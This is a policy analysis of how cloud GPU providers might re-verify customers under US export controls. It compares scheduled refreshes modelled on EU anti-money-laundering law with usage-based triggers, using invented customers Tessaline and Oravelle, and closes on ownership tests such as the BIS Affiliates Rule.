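Providers instead propose more than a single check, and the larger ones already do much of it. NSTAC's draft describes current practice, starting with fraud control at sign-up. Providers block automated registrations, work with payment processors to reject stolen cards, and compare the details a customer gives. If the postal address is in one country and the phone number or IP address in another, they may refuse the account. Some train machine-learning models on past abusive accounts and use the models to reject applicants or give them a trust score.

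Most providers cannot see what a customer runs after sign-up, but they can scan metadata (records of connections and usage rather than content), billing history and changes in how much the customer uses. They may also block the port that spammers use for bulk email, and connections to servers known to control malware. Abuse desks take reports from victims, security researchers, governments and other companies. If staff find something suspicious, they can freeze the account while they investigate, then suspend it and stop the same customer from signing up again. Providers usually do this without waiting for a court order.

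So this position already includes a good deal of monitoring after sign-up. This monitoring differs from re-verification because the provider is looking for harm and doesn't have to update its record of who the customer is. It suits a case like Tessaline's stolen password, because the companies the thief scanned could complain.

Reports depend on someone noticing a problem and wanting to disclose it. Victims of an attack may do so, but the sale of Tessaline to a company with a parent in Shenzhen has no victim who would contact an abuse desk. The most likely source is a government that has learned of the sale from its own intelligence or another company's filings, and BIS can already act on such knowledge by notifying the provider. If agencies did this often and quickly, the case for having every provider search for new owners would be much weaker. But NSTAC itself found that the law restricts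 sharing classified information and that officials face administrative barriers to giving details to people without clearances, so a small GPU company in Singapore seems unlikely to be briefed.

### Exemption for good security practice

Supporters of this position mainly ask for rules that let providers use these practices instead of identity checks. CCIA and its fellow signatories asked Commerce to put more weight on the draft's exemption for providers that run an abuse-deterrence programme. NSTAC wanted a joint task force of government and industry to write down the best practices, and Commerce to assess them, before Commerce required anyone to collect identity data.

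The Internet Infrastructure Coalition liked the idea of the exemption but objected to the draft version. Exempt providers would have to consider suspicious identity evidence, among other warning signs, which they could do only by collecting identity evidence. Commerce also set no deadline for deciding on applications. It could revoke an exemption at any time, without a stated standard or an appeal, even if a company had spent a year building a programme to qualify. These criticisms are fair, and Commerce could address all of them without giving up the exemption.

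Who could qualify for the exemption would be a harder problem to fix. NSTAC notes that small and mid-size providers often lack the tools and staff for this work. Some may also prefer not to look for abuse, because finding it can expose them to claims from customers or regulators, and wrongly cutting off a customer can lead to a lawsuit. The exemption would probably go first to the large clouds, leaving small companies with the identity programme they say they can't afford.

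The coalition asked that, if Commerce insisted on identity checks, it provide safe harbours, which are steps that would count as compliance whatever the result. Under one of them, a provider selling more than mass-market products to a foreign company would meet its duty to obtain ownership information by making at least two good-faith requests during and after sign-up, and then asking every year. So even the fullest statement of the case against re-verification includes a small scheduled refresh. But the customer would have to do very little, since Tessaline could ignore the yearly email and the provider would still have complied.

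## The case for re-verifying every customer on a schedule

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was prepared to accept a yearly request to customers. This would become a real check if the provider also compared their answers with other sources and acted when customers did not reply. A scheduled refresh does this for every customer, and more often for larger or riskier ones.

The main advantage of scheduled re-verification is that the provider doesn't have to notice anything first. Tessaline's jobs on the cluster didn't change when the company was sold, and the new owner had every reason to keep them the same. A customer can still lie during a review, but it can't delay the review by behaving normally. The provider also doesn't need a detection system, so a data-center operator with a few hundred chips could run the schedule with a spreadsheet and a subscription to company registries.

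A schedule also limits how old a record can get. If a provider reviews customers every year and gives them 60 days to answer, the ownership entry for any customer that still has access is at most about 14 months old. A system that relies on alerts cannot guarantee this, because a customer with no alerts may have changed without anyone noticing.

Auditors can easily check a schedule by sorting customer files by date of last review and counting the overdue ones. Auditing an alert system is harder because they have to judge what it should have caught. The overdue count also avoids the flaw in Commerce's proposed annual certification, which could make the least diligent providers look better than they are. But a review date shows only that someone closed the review, possibly without looking at much.

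### A refresh of one corporate customer

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), covers banks, notaries, lawyers and other businesses that criminals might use to move money. It does not cover cloud providers, but it is a useful guide to what a refresh should contain. Suppose Tessaline's provider carries out a yearly refresh in month 24, after the sale, the subletting and the stolen password.

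The provider first checks that the customer legally exists, which it can do without contacting them. A fresh registry extract shows whether the company is still registered, under what name and legal form, and who its directors are. EU firms must also record any nominees, who hold shares or a directorship on somebody else's behalf. Tessaline passes this step.

The same extract shows a holding company with 70% of the shares, so the provider follows the chain upwards. The EU regulation uses the same 25% threshold as Commerce's draft and multiplies indirect stakes along the chain. If the Shenzhen parent owns all of the holding company, a person with 30% of the parent has only 21% of Tessaline. That person is still a beneficial owner, because the parent controls Tessaline and the regulation also counts anyone with 25% of a controlling company. If nobody qualifies, the firm must record that and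 identify the senior managers instead. Companies must also keep an up-to-date description of the ownership chain that names each company in it. This description matters more to a compute provider than the percentages, because it identifies the ultimate parent.

The next step is to check the authorised users. EU firms must verify that anyone acting for a customer has the authority to do so. A compute provider should also confirm who holds administrator rights, since these people can add users, issue access keys and start clusters. It can compare the customer's list of users with its own access logs and remove access for employees who have left. Making everyone reset their passwords as well may lock out Tessaline's thief, even if the provider never detects him.

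The provider then checks that the account paying the bill still belongs to the customer. Tessaline's does, but this check would expose a customer whose invoices an unrelated company had begun to pay. The provider also compares Tessaline's original statement of purpose (X-ray software on 64 GPUs) with the 1,024 GPUs on the bill, and asks for a new statement. EU firms can ask customers how much activity they expect. A cloud provider could similarly ask for expected chip-hours over the coming year and compare later use with that estimate.

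When the provider asks about sublessees, Tessaline may deny having any, and the provider has little means of checking. A false written answer would at least give the provider grounds to end the contract. If Tessaline discloses a sublessee, the provider asks for that firm's name, owners and share of the cluster.

Re-screening should come after these steps, because running it first would only compare the two founders with the lists again. A provider does not need to wait for the refresh to check customers against changes to the lists. Under the EU regulation, banks and other financial firms must recheck their customers whenever the authorities add a name to the financial sanctions lists, and a provider could automate the same comparison cheaply.

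If Tessaline does not reply, the provider might refuse new orders after 30 days, block new jobs after 45 and lock the GPUs after 60. It should try a second contact before locking anything, because the founder who used to read those emails may have left after the sale, and hospitals may depend on the service. EU firms that cannot complete their checks must end the relationship and consider reporting the customer to the authorities, but they need not dispose of assets they have a duty to protect. A provider could likewise keep the customer's data and model files after cutting off the customer's access to GPUs. In June 2026, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) proposed letting firms suspend or restrict transactions before ending a relationship if they managed the risk in the meantime, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*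 (2026).

### Intervals in banking and in EU law

Banks commonly sort customers into three tiers and review high-risk ones every year, medium-risk ones every three years and low-risk ones every five. These intervals are a convention, and the middle one in particular depends on each bank's policy.

Article 26 of the EU regulation makes the one-year and five-year intervals legal limits. Firms must update customer information at intervals that depend on risk, but at least once a year for higher-risk customers (those subject to enhanced checks) and at least every five years for all others. A bank could keep its three-year tier, but the EU does not require one. The limits apply from 10 July 2027, according to A&L Goodbody's *AMLA consults on draft RTS on CDD measures and triggers*.

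Scheduled reviews are only a backstop in this model. Firms must also review a customer when its relevant circumstances change, when they learn a relevant fact about it, and in any year when the law already obliges them to contact it about its beneficial owners. They must monitor transactions throughout. The EU therefore treats neither a schedule nor event triggers as sufficient alone.

AMLA published its final guidelines on this monitoring on 2 December 2026. Abbott Pugh (2026) summarizes their provisions on ownership in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*. He develops a tool for publishing ownership data, so he has a stake in the subject, but he quotes the guidelines paragraph by paragraph. Under the guidelines, firms should use company registries and public databases to detect changes of owner, and where information needs verifying, "a customer's statement alone should not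 be considered sufficient". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's proposed safe harbour would not meet that standard.

For a low-risk customer with no activity, AMLA also lets firms carry out a lighter review, which can still include checking business registers for changes of ownership. AMLA's reason is that a change of owner can create risks even when the account is quiet, as Tessaline's was after the sale. AMLA considered listing the registers firms must consult but left the choice to them.

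AMLA's separate standards on customer checks are not yet law. AMLA completed them at the end of September 2026, after a consultation that drew 325 responses, according to its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026). The European Commission still has to adopt them, and AMLA proposes that they apply six months after they enter into force. They would therefore have to enter into force by 10 January 2027 to apply from the same date as the regulation. A draft article on low-risk customers, published in Springlex's *Article 23 Customer identification data updates in low-risk situations*, allowed lighter updating only if relevant circumstances had not changed, no event had required an update and there had been no suspicious activity. The five-year limit still applied to these customers.

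Firms can bring old customer files up to the new standard in stages. At a hearing, AMLA officials indicated that firms should start with high-risk customers and update the others within the applicable period, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead*. A compute provider starting scheduled checks with thousands of old accounts would face a similar backlog and could work through it in the same order.

### Tiers for compute customers

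A bank's risk rating depends partly on judgement about a customer's country, business and source of money. A compute provider has a simpler measure in its own bills. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP, described by the National Law Review, is a natural lower limit for the top tier. A provider could then set intervals like these, counting each H100 as about 16,000 TPP:

| Tier | Allocation to one customer | Approximate number of H100s | Full refresh |
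|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over 12 million TPP | More than 750 | Every six months |
| Medium | 1.2 to 12 million TPP | 75 to 750 | Every year |
| Small | Under 1.2 million TPP | Fewer than 75 | Every five years, with automatic registry and list checks every year |

The top tier has a shorter interval than in banking because a 200-day training run could start and finish between two yearly reviews. At least one six-monthly review would always fall during such a run. The lower limit of the medium tier is a tenth of BIS's threshold, in case BIS adds together the computing of different restricted companies.

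Tessaline would start in the small tier with about 1 million TPP. Its larger order in month 7 would move it to the large tier and prompt a review, with further reviews due in months 13 and 19. Even if the month 13 review came just before the sale, the month 19 review would find the holding company. Had Tessaline stayed in the small tier, its next full refresh would have been in month 60, though the yearly registry check might have caught the new shareholder. The schedule therefore works much better if the provider recalculates tiers whenever an order changes, which it can do using only its billing system.

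Size is an imperfect guide to risk. A reseller with 50 GPUs may be harder to vet than a university with 2,000, so resellers probably belong at least one tier higher than their size alone would put them. A customer could also stay in the small tier by renting 70 GPUs through each of several subsidiaries. To prevent this, the provider has to add up the GPUs across accounts that share an owner, which requires knowing who the owners are.

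Most of the work would come from the smallest customers. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 are large and 200 medium. It would carry out 40 full reviews a year in the top tier, 200 in the middle and 1,956 at the bottom, so 89% of its reviews would concern customers with fewer than 75 H100s. Dropping full reviews for that tier and keeping the automatic checks would remove most of the work. The provider would then no longer fully re-verify every customer and would probably miss some sublessees and nominees, but that seems acceptable for accounts this small.

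### Reviews that find nothing

Critics of periodic review object that most customers have not changed when their review comes due. The European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on Customer Due Diligence* (2026) asked AMLA to avoid "unnecessary re-verification" where a firm has already properly established a customer's identity. This is plainly right for some facts. A director's date of birth does not change, and asking a director for the same passport again is mostly an annoyance. CMS reports that AMLA's June draft made a similar concession on expired identity documents, letting firms decide based on risk whether to collect new ones.

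The objection is weaker for facts that do change, such as shareholders, administrators and subtenants. A provider can check shareholders in a registry and administrators in its own logs, so it may need to ask the customer only about subtenants and anything that doesn't match. If one in 20 large customers changes owner in a given year, a provider that reviews them all yearly at the highest bank price of $4,500 a review spends $90,000, on average, to find each new owner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the new owner is a restricted company, and on what else the reviews turn up. A review that finds no changes also has some value, because the provider can show a chip supplier or BIS that it checked its information recently.

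### Customers who prepare for the date

A customer that knows its review date can plan around it. The buyer of Tessaline could complete the purchase the day after a review and avoid scrutiny until the next one, or end the sublease for a week so that the answer about subtenants is true on the day of the review. Checking registries between reviews can help the provider detect the purchase, but registries don't record subleases.

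Unannounced reviews would make both tricks riskier, but a provider should use them in addition to scheduled reviews, not in place of them. If it reviewed each customer on one random day per calendar year, two reviews could fall almost two years apart, nearly doubling the limit on the age of the record. It could instead keep the fixed date and also review a few large customers each year without notice. It should also ask about the whole period since the last review ("Who has used these GPUs since January?") rather than about the present. A customer that had paused its subletting for the week of the review would then have to lie to pass.

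### The nominee who passes again

A nominee director or an impostor with a stolen passport can pass the same check every year, and the provider may trust the file more after five passes. EU firms must ask about nominees, but a nominee hired to hide the real owner will presumably not admit it.

Live checks can make this harder if the provider checks the people who run the account. In a video call, an administrator would show identification, sign in with the company's credentials and enter a code that the provider sends to the account during the call. The provider should choose whom to call from its access logs, because a list from the customer could consist of people who rarely log in. The provider might learn, for example, that the director has never signed in and that the busiest administrator works for a company it has never heard of, which it could not learn from a passport.

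The hidden user can prepare for this too, by giving the nominee administrator rights and coaching him. The nominee would then have to log in regularly to appear in the records, which takes more effort than signing a form once. The checks would do little against a restricted company that buys a real firm and keeps its engineers. Tessaline's staff would pass a live check honestly after the sale, and some might not know who now owns the company. The provider would still need the ownership step of the refresh to find that out.

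## The case for re-checking when use or behaviour changes

A scheduled refresh happens because time has passed, but time alone does not make a customer riskier. Tessaline had changed little between month 1 and month 6, and the time to ask questions was month 7, when its order grew. Supporters of triggers want providers to focus their checks on moments like that and leave unchanged customers alone.

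Compute providers are well placed to re-check customers when their use changes, because they keep the chips and measure how much each customer uses them. They can also reduce or end a customer's access at any time, as Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. A company that sells a chip usually loses track of it after delivery and cannot cut off access to it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, conclude that even thorough KYC checks by a chip exporter help only before the sale and cannot serve as ongoing monitoring.

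### Egan and Heim's proposal

In 2023, after Microsoft had called for KYC checks on customers of advanced AI computing, Egan and Heim described how triggers might work. Their scheme starts with a threshold, measured in the total number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a customer's chips perform. They suggested setting it at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. The government would revise it regularly, since developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing.

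For customers below the threshold, the provider keeps a running count from its invoices, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The warnings give the provider time to check a customer and its owners before the customer reaches the threshold. A customer that reaches it without completing the checks loses access.

Above the threshold, the provider would keep monitoring use, but not in enough detail to reveal the customer's code or data. It would reassess a customer whose purchases outgrow the declared project or whose use does not fit the stated purpose, for example if an account opened to run a finished model shows signs of training. It would also look into subletting where relevant. The proposal refers to "sublessors", strictly the customers who sublet, but the inquiry is only useful if it also covers the subtenants, since the provider knows nothing about them.

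The provider would report customers that matched an official high-risk profile. Signs could include unclear funding, large data flows to or from a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than developers normally use for leading models.

A customer's total billed computing can cross a threshold even if no single model it trains does. Egan and Heim note that developers may use two to four times as much computing on a whole project as on the final training run, because they experiment first. High usage is therefore a reason to ask the customer questions, but it doesn't prove that the customer trained a model above the threshold.

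Egan and Heim's threshold also differs from BIS's 2026 limit because it counts the total computing a customer uses over time, while BIS counts how much computing power the customer can use at once. The revoked Executive Order 14110 set its reporting level at 10^26 operations. Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of that size would take 48,000 H100s for 60 days if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. At the same rate, 758 H100s, enough to exceed BIS's limit, would need more than ten years. A provider that monitored only total operations would almost never be alerted when a restricted company exceeded BIS's limit, so it has to monitor rented capacity as well.

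### What providers already record

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) found in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers already hold most of the data they would need to run such a scheme. They based this on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with six of them between October 2023 and February 2024.

Customers can fake much of the information they give about themselves, but they can hardly falsify billing records, because the provider creates them. Providers also measure power use and network traffic across a cluster to keep it running properly, and some providers record how busy each chip and its memory are. Customers can distort these technical measurements by changing how their software runs, but this usually makes the software less efficient.

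Chip-level readings are harder to get when a customer rents "bare metal" (whole machines on which the customer controls all the software), but the provider still runs the network.

Providers can check the largest customers thoroughly because there are very few of them. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million on rented chips, and that fewer than a dozen organisations were training at that scale. These customers need thousands of chips connected by fast links in one cluster, and at the time anyone wanting more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. Egan and Heim expected most other customers to be far below that scale. Heim and colleagues suggest that checks on this small group borrow from banks' checks on high-risk customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners, a step no provider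 could afford for every customer.

This reasoning only partly applies to the BIS limit. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $33 million, less than a tenth of their figure for a 10^26 run. Far more companies can pay that, and some will have ordinary business reasons to rent 600 or 900 chips. A provider can therefore expect some honest customers close to the limit, though they will probably be a small share of its accounts.

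Later work mostly adds obligations to the 2023 idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers log all access and use under each user's identity and refuse unverified users any computing above a threshold. Regulators would inspect the logs. Avellar and Grunewald propose independent audits of how much computing cloud providers supply customers. They rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and note that nobody uses them for export controls yet. Audits would help with a problem that Heim and colleagues also raise: a provider may have a financial interest in its customer's success. A provider that owns a share of an AI developer, or depends on it for much of its revenue, has little reason to act on its own alerts.

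### Triggers for a GPU account

Egan and Heim left the details of triggers to governments and providers. A provider could start with the following triggers, which apply their 50% and 80% warnings to BIS's limit of 12 million TPP. The thresholds are illustrative, and each provider would need to adjust them after seeing how often they produced alerts.

| Change | Where the provider sees it | When to ask the customer | Likely innocent cause |
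|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in reserved chips | Orders and billing | More than 50% above the approved amount, or on passing 6, 9.6 or 12 million TPP (379, 607 or 758 H100s) | A new contract, or an overlap while moving to newer chips |
| Switch from serving a model to training one | Network traffic and chip utilisation | Training pattern for seven days on an account approved for serving | Updating the customer's own model with new data |
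| New access locations | Login records | First administrator login from a country not on file, or most logins from new places for two weeks | Travel, a remote employee or a new office |
| New payer | Payment records | First payment from a company not on file | A group finance department or a change of bank |
| New administrators | Account permissions | Half the administrators replaced within 30 days, or one added from an unknown company | Staff turnover or an IT contractor |
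| Several accounts acting as one | Shared payers, shared administrators and traffic between clusters | Combined chips pass a threshold that applies to one customer | Sister companies, or departments of one university |

Most of these triggers compare current use with what the customer declared at sign-up. If the customer's file says only "AI research", almost any activity fits it. The provider therefore needs specific answers at sign-up, such as the number of chips the customer expects to use, the countries its staff will log in from and the company that will pay. It also has to update those answers whenever it accepts an explanation for a change, or the same change will keep triggering alerts.

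Some signals are more informative in combination. A new payer is usually an accounting change, and a new administrator is usually routine in a growing firm. If both appear in the same month along with logins from a new country, somebody may have bought the account. A provider could ask a short question after one signal and start a fuller review after two or three. Data-protection law may limit how closely the provider can track named employees.

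For Tessaline, these triggers would catch the stolen password only if the thief logged in from abroad or the provider also asked about unusual logins within Singapore. They would miss the sale, so a provider needs separate triggers for changes of ownership.

### From 200 chips to 760

Oravelle is another invented customer, a Malaysian company that turns recorded phone calls into text. A provider with a data center in Malaysia has approved it for 200 H100s, about 3.2 million TPP, to run its finished speech model. In March, Oravelle orders 180 more, which brings it to 380 chips and about 6 million TPP, past the lowest warning threshold. The provider asks why, is told that business is good, checks that the registry still shows the same owners and raises the approved amount to 380.

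In June, Oravelle adds 190 chips and reaches 570, or 9 million TPP. This is exactly 50% above the approved amount and below the next warning, so there is no alert. In September it orders 190 more, which would bring the total to 760 chips, or just over 12 million TPP at 15,832 TPP each (the National Law Review's figure for an H100). Each order was well below 512 chips, so Oravelle may never have negotiated with a salesperson who could have noticed the growth.

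Passing 758 chips breaks no rule unless Oravelle is a restricted company, which is what the alert is meant to find out.

The billing system compares Oravelle's September order with the customer file before it assigns any chips, so the provider can hold back the 190 chips not yet in use and leave the other 570 running. A member of staff first looks for a clerical explanation for any alert. If Oravelle is moving to another cluster and will return the old chips within two weeks, the provider can approve the overlap with an end date.

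If there is no such explanation, the provider writes to Oravelle the same day. It asks what the extra chips are for, who will use them, who will pay, and whether the company's owners have changed since March. It also asks for a reply within a week and one supporting document, such as the contract that created the demand. It does not need new copies of the directors' passports.

The provider then checks the customer's answers against the activity it can see. If Oravelle says it has won a contract with a telephone company, for example, its traffic to outside users should have grown, and its chips should be busier by day than at night. Avellar and Grunewald also describe comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business in public records. They rate this check's effectiveness as low, but it costs little and could expose a customer whose registered business is quite different from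 its declared use.

If the answers fit, the provider releases the chips, sets the approved amount at 760 and records why. If the provider also runs a scheduled refresh, it moves Oravelle to the top tier.

Suppose instead that the chips have been training a new model since July, and that a Hong Kong company paid the last two invoices. Neither fact proves anything improper, but together they justify a fuller review that repeats the ownership, screening and administrator steps of a full refresh, using documents that do not come from the customer.

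**Restriction.** If the review finds a parent company in Shenzhen, the provider refuses the last 190 chips unless it obtains a licence. It could probably keep serving Oravelle at 570 chips, which total only 9 million TPP, as long as no other restricted customers count towards the limit and Oravelle is not the data center's main user. If Oravelle does not answer, the provider can still easily refuse further growth first, then cut the existing chips in stages, as in a scheduled refresh. Heim and colleagues list intermediate measures, including slower access, less computing and stopping one workload, and compare them to a bank holding a payment while it investigates.

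### Inferring the work from power, network and utilisation data

Without opening any files, Oravelle's provider could tell that the chips were training a model, because training and serving use machines differently. In large-scale training, many chips work on one model and exchange updates over fast links at regular intervals, and little data may enter or leave the cluster for weeks. In serving, small groups of chips each answer separate users, so there is constant traffic to many internet addresses, and the traffic often falls at night. Heim and Egan list these differences among the signs a provider could use.

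The provider can also estimate how much computing the work consumed. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the hours rented gives an upper limit. Readings of how busy the chips were give a closer estimate. But the same total could come from one large training run or twenty small ones, so the provider also needs the network data to see which machines were working together.

Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could do this routinely. The provider lists which few of its cluster types could train a leading model, then collects labelled examples of different jobs running on them. It uses these examples to set simple limits or train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types. Customers who rent one of these clusters declare what they will run, and the provider checks the declaration with the classifier. Staff follow up when the classifier's result is uncertain.

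The evidence available in 2024 was encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy after training on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers had generated most of the labelled data in such studies themselves, using a small range of machines and fairly standard software. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Errors matter less if they only lead to emails asking customers what they are doing, though the number of such emails still matters.

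A larger test came two years later. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine basic readings that Nvidia chips provide without slowing down, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and how busy the chip is. They took the readings once a second while running 162 different jobs a total of 1,404 times on nine GPU models, from laptop chips to the B200. The jobs included training and running AI models, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Their classifier correctly identified whether a job was training 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other jobs. It worked nearly as well with five seconds of data as with thirty.

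These figures pool ordinary and disguised jobs. Accuracy was clearly lower on the hardest disguised jobs when the classifier had not seen that type of disguise. The setting is still a good match for a compute provider, because one of the opponents Rahman and Tajdari considered was a cloud tenant who controls its own software but not the provider's systems. However, the tests used at most eight GPUs at a time, and Oravelle has 760. Larger jobs may well be easier to recognise because of the traffic between machines, but the study did not show this.

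Power draw alone may be enough to identify a workload in some conditions. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes using a probe to measure the power draw of a single H200 GPU ten million times a second. The 930 five-second samples covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.955 out of 1. After the researchers trained it on disguised jobs, it caught at least 99% of training under three of the four types of disguise they tried, each new to the version of the classifier tested.

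*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, stating that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation or financial modelling. The two sources probably describe different measurements. An electricity meter for a whole cluster shows that it is drawing a lot of power for a long time, which is true of many kinds of work, whereas a probe on one chip can show how power draw varies within each second. Few providers are likely to fit such probes to every GPU, so they would combine ordinary power readings with network and utilisation data.

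Finer distinctions are harder to make. BIS's exclusion for commercial recommender systems would require a provider to tell one kind of finished model from another. Rahman and Tajdari describe a tool, WAVE, that identifies families of such workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but it adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, which no customer paying by the hour would accept. For this exclusion, the provider would mostly have to rely on the customer's documents.

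Any classifier also needs maintenance, because developers change how they train models and each generation of chips has different normal readings. Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier trained on one data-center GPU was consistently more than 90% accurate on others, but classifiers trained on consumer chips often did much worse on data-center ones. A provider that installs new hardware would have to collect new examples before trusting the classifier's alerts.

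### Customers who stay below the thresholds or split their orders

A customer that knows the thresholds can stay just under them. For a restricted company this may simply be compliance, since the BIS rule permits it to rent up to 12 million TPP. It is more of a problem where the thresholds are meant to identify developers of very large models. Heim and Egan proposed that providers also tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing they had supplied to each region, including below the threshold. A sudden rise in small orders from one country could then prompt a closer look, though the reports would not identify the customers responsible.

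The more serious objection is that customers could split their orders to avoid a re-check. US banks face the same practice, known as structuring, when customers break up payments to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold. If the accounts are all with one provider, they are likely to have something in common, such as a payer or an administrator, and they have to exchange data if they are working on one model. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for a single provider to detect a training run spread across its own data centers.

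No provider can see accounts at other companies, so a developer could evade checks by splitting a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues think the economics of training would limit this for the largest models. Each new generation of leading models tends to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is slightly above what current models need, a developer would have to divide the next model's training among more than ten providers. Few providers have enough chips, and training across distant sites is slow and difficult.

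That argument is much weaker for the BIS limit. A restricted company that wants 1,500 H100s could use 750 at each of two unrelated data centers, both under 12 million TPP. If it ran one job across them, BIS might treat the sites as linked, but neither operator could easily detect the shared job. A company that serves finished models loses almost nothing by splitting, because separate copies of a model can run in different places. Much of this gap comes from the rule itself, so better alerts at each provider would not close it.

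Providers could compare customer lists to identify some of the customers who rent large amounts of compute from more than one of them. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim want official guidance first. Providers could instead send the information only to the government, which would do the comparison itself.

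The method works only if both lists contain the same name. If a company rents 750 chips through one subsidiary and 750 through another, the names won't match unless each provider has recorded the ultimate parent.

### What usage cannot show

Even a perfect classifier would identify the work but not who benefits from it. After the sale, Tessaline's cluster still trains software for reading chest X-rays, and its power and network readings look the same whether the finished software goes to hospitals in Singapore or to the parent company in Shenzhen.

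Account records can help, since whoever benefits will often pay an invoice, log in or receive large amounts of data. Egan and Heim include login addresses and data flows among their possible warning signs for this reason. But a new parent company that leaves the local staff in charge may not appear in these records, because its subsidiary can pay the bills, run the jobs and pass on the results by other means.

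Usage data shows almost exactly how much computing a customer gets but very little about who owns the customer. This is a serious limit for export controls, because BIS's test depends mainly on the customer's parent and the amount of computing. Usage data is more useful for finding undisclosed developers of large models, because governments want to know the size and type of their work. Such a developer can keep the same owners, staff and bank for years, and a sudden month of heavy training may be the only visible change.

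## Can a provider tell when a customer changes owner?

Usage data reveals little about who owns a customer, so an ownership trigger has to rely on other information, which must arrive soon after the change. If a provider first learns of a sale at its yearly refresh, the trigger has added nothing to that check. Whether a change counts also depends on which ownership test the provider applies. US agencies have written several since 2024, and their results can differ for the same company.

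### People, headquarters and shares

Under the 2024 draft from the Department of Commerce, a customer's owners are the people who hold at least 25% of it or have substantial control over it. A company that buys a stake never counts as an owner itself, so the provider has to look for a person behind it.

The November 2026 rule bases its licence requirement on headquarters. It also involves a wider inquiry into any ownership or control from the restricted countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary gives no minimum share for this. Read literally, the inquiry covers a Shanghai fund's 0.1% stake in a publicly traded customer, although a stake that small falls far short of making the customer a restricted company.

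The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already written a test based on share ownership, the Affiliates Rule (*Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, 2025). Until then, the restrictions on a company on the Entity List did not extend to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed that too. BIS worried that listed companies would keep setting up new firms, each of which it would then have to add. Under the rule, a foreign company at least 50% owned by one or more listed parties faces the same restrictions as those owners. Listed parties are companies on the Entity List or on a separate list of military end users, and some sanctioned persons. According to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025), the two company lists had over 3,000 names, and the rule had probably raised the number of restricted companies to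 tens of thousands.

BIS's 50% rule adds separate stakes together, so it covers a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*, 2026). A company that the rule covers also counts as a listed owner of the companies below it. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a customer. The rule covers the customer because it covers the holding company, although multiplying the stakes, as EU law does for its own threshold, gives only 25%. If the listed company instead owned 49% of the holding company, and the holding company owned all of the customer, the rule would not cover the customer, even though the multiplied stake would be 49%.

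Control does not count towards the 50% threshold, so a listed company that holds 40% of a customer's shares and most of its board seats stays below it. BIS still treats significant minority stakes and shared directors as red flags that call for further inquiry.

The Affiliates Rule also holds exporters strictly liable, so not knowing about an owner is no defence, although it can affect the penalty. Under the November 2026 rule, whether a provider needed a licence depends on what it knew. But the Affiliates Rule applies to exports of goods, software and technology, and BIS has long held that renting out computing exports nothing. On that view, a provider would breach the rule only by also sending such a customer something controlled. The rule still matters to providers because a customer that doesn't appear on the Entity List may be restricted because of its owner.

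### Is the Affiliates Rule in force?

The Affiliates Rule is not in force as of December 2026. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. On the day that year ended, BIS published an extension of the suspension through 10 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States had agreed to the suspension in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports.

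BIS has not repealed or changed the rule, and Dechert expects the requirements to return after that date unless BIS acts again (*A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). BIS set aside the public comments on the original rule when it granted the extension. It had asked whether the threshold should be lower than 50%, and that question is still open.

Lawyers disagree about whether the suspension covers Red Flag 29, a warning sign that BIS added as part of the rule. It applies to exporters who cannot work out how much of a foreign company listed parties own, and requires them to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before going ahead. Crowell & Moring say this duty continues, while Dechert say the suspension includes the rule's "related provisions". Dechert's reading seems more natural, because BIS put the red flag in a supplement to Part 732 of the regulations, and Crowell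 & Moring's own article lists Part 732 among the parts that the extension amends. The dispute matters little for a data center abroad, because the November 2026 rule gives it a reason to ask about ownership anyway.

### Two share sales and a new listing

Suppose Oravelle, the Malaysian speech company, has two founders who own 60% and 40%, and its provider has approved it for 760 H100s, just over 12 million TPP. In October the founders sell 30% of the company to a Shanghai firm that is on the Entity List and has thousands of small shareholders, and keep 42% and 28%. In December they sell another 20% to an unconnected Beijing firm that is also on the Entity List and widely held, leaving them with 30% and 20%.

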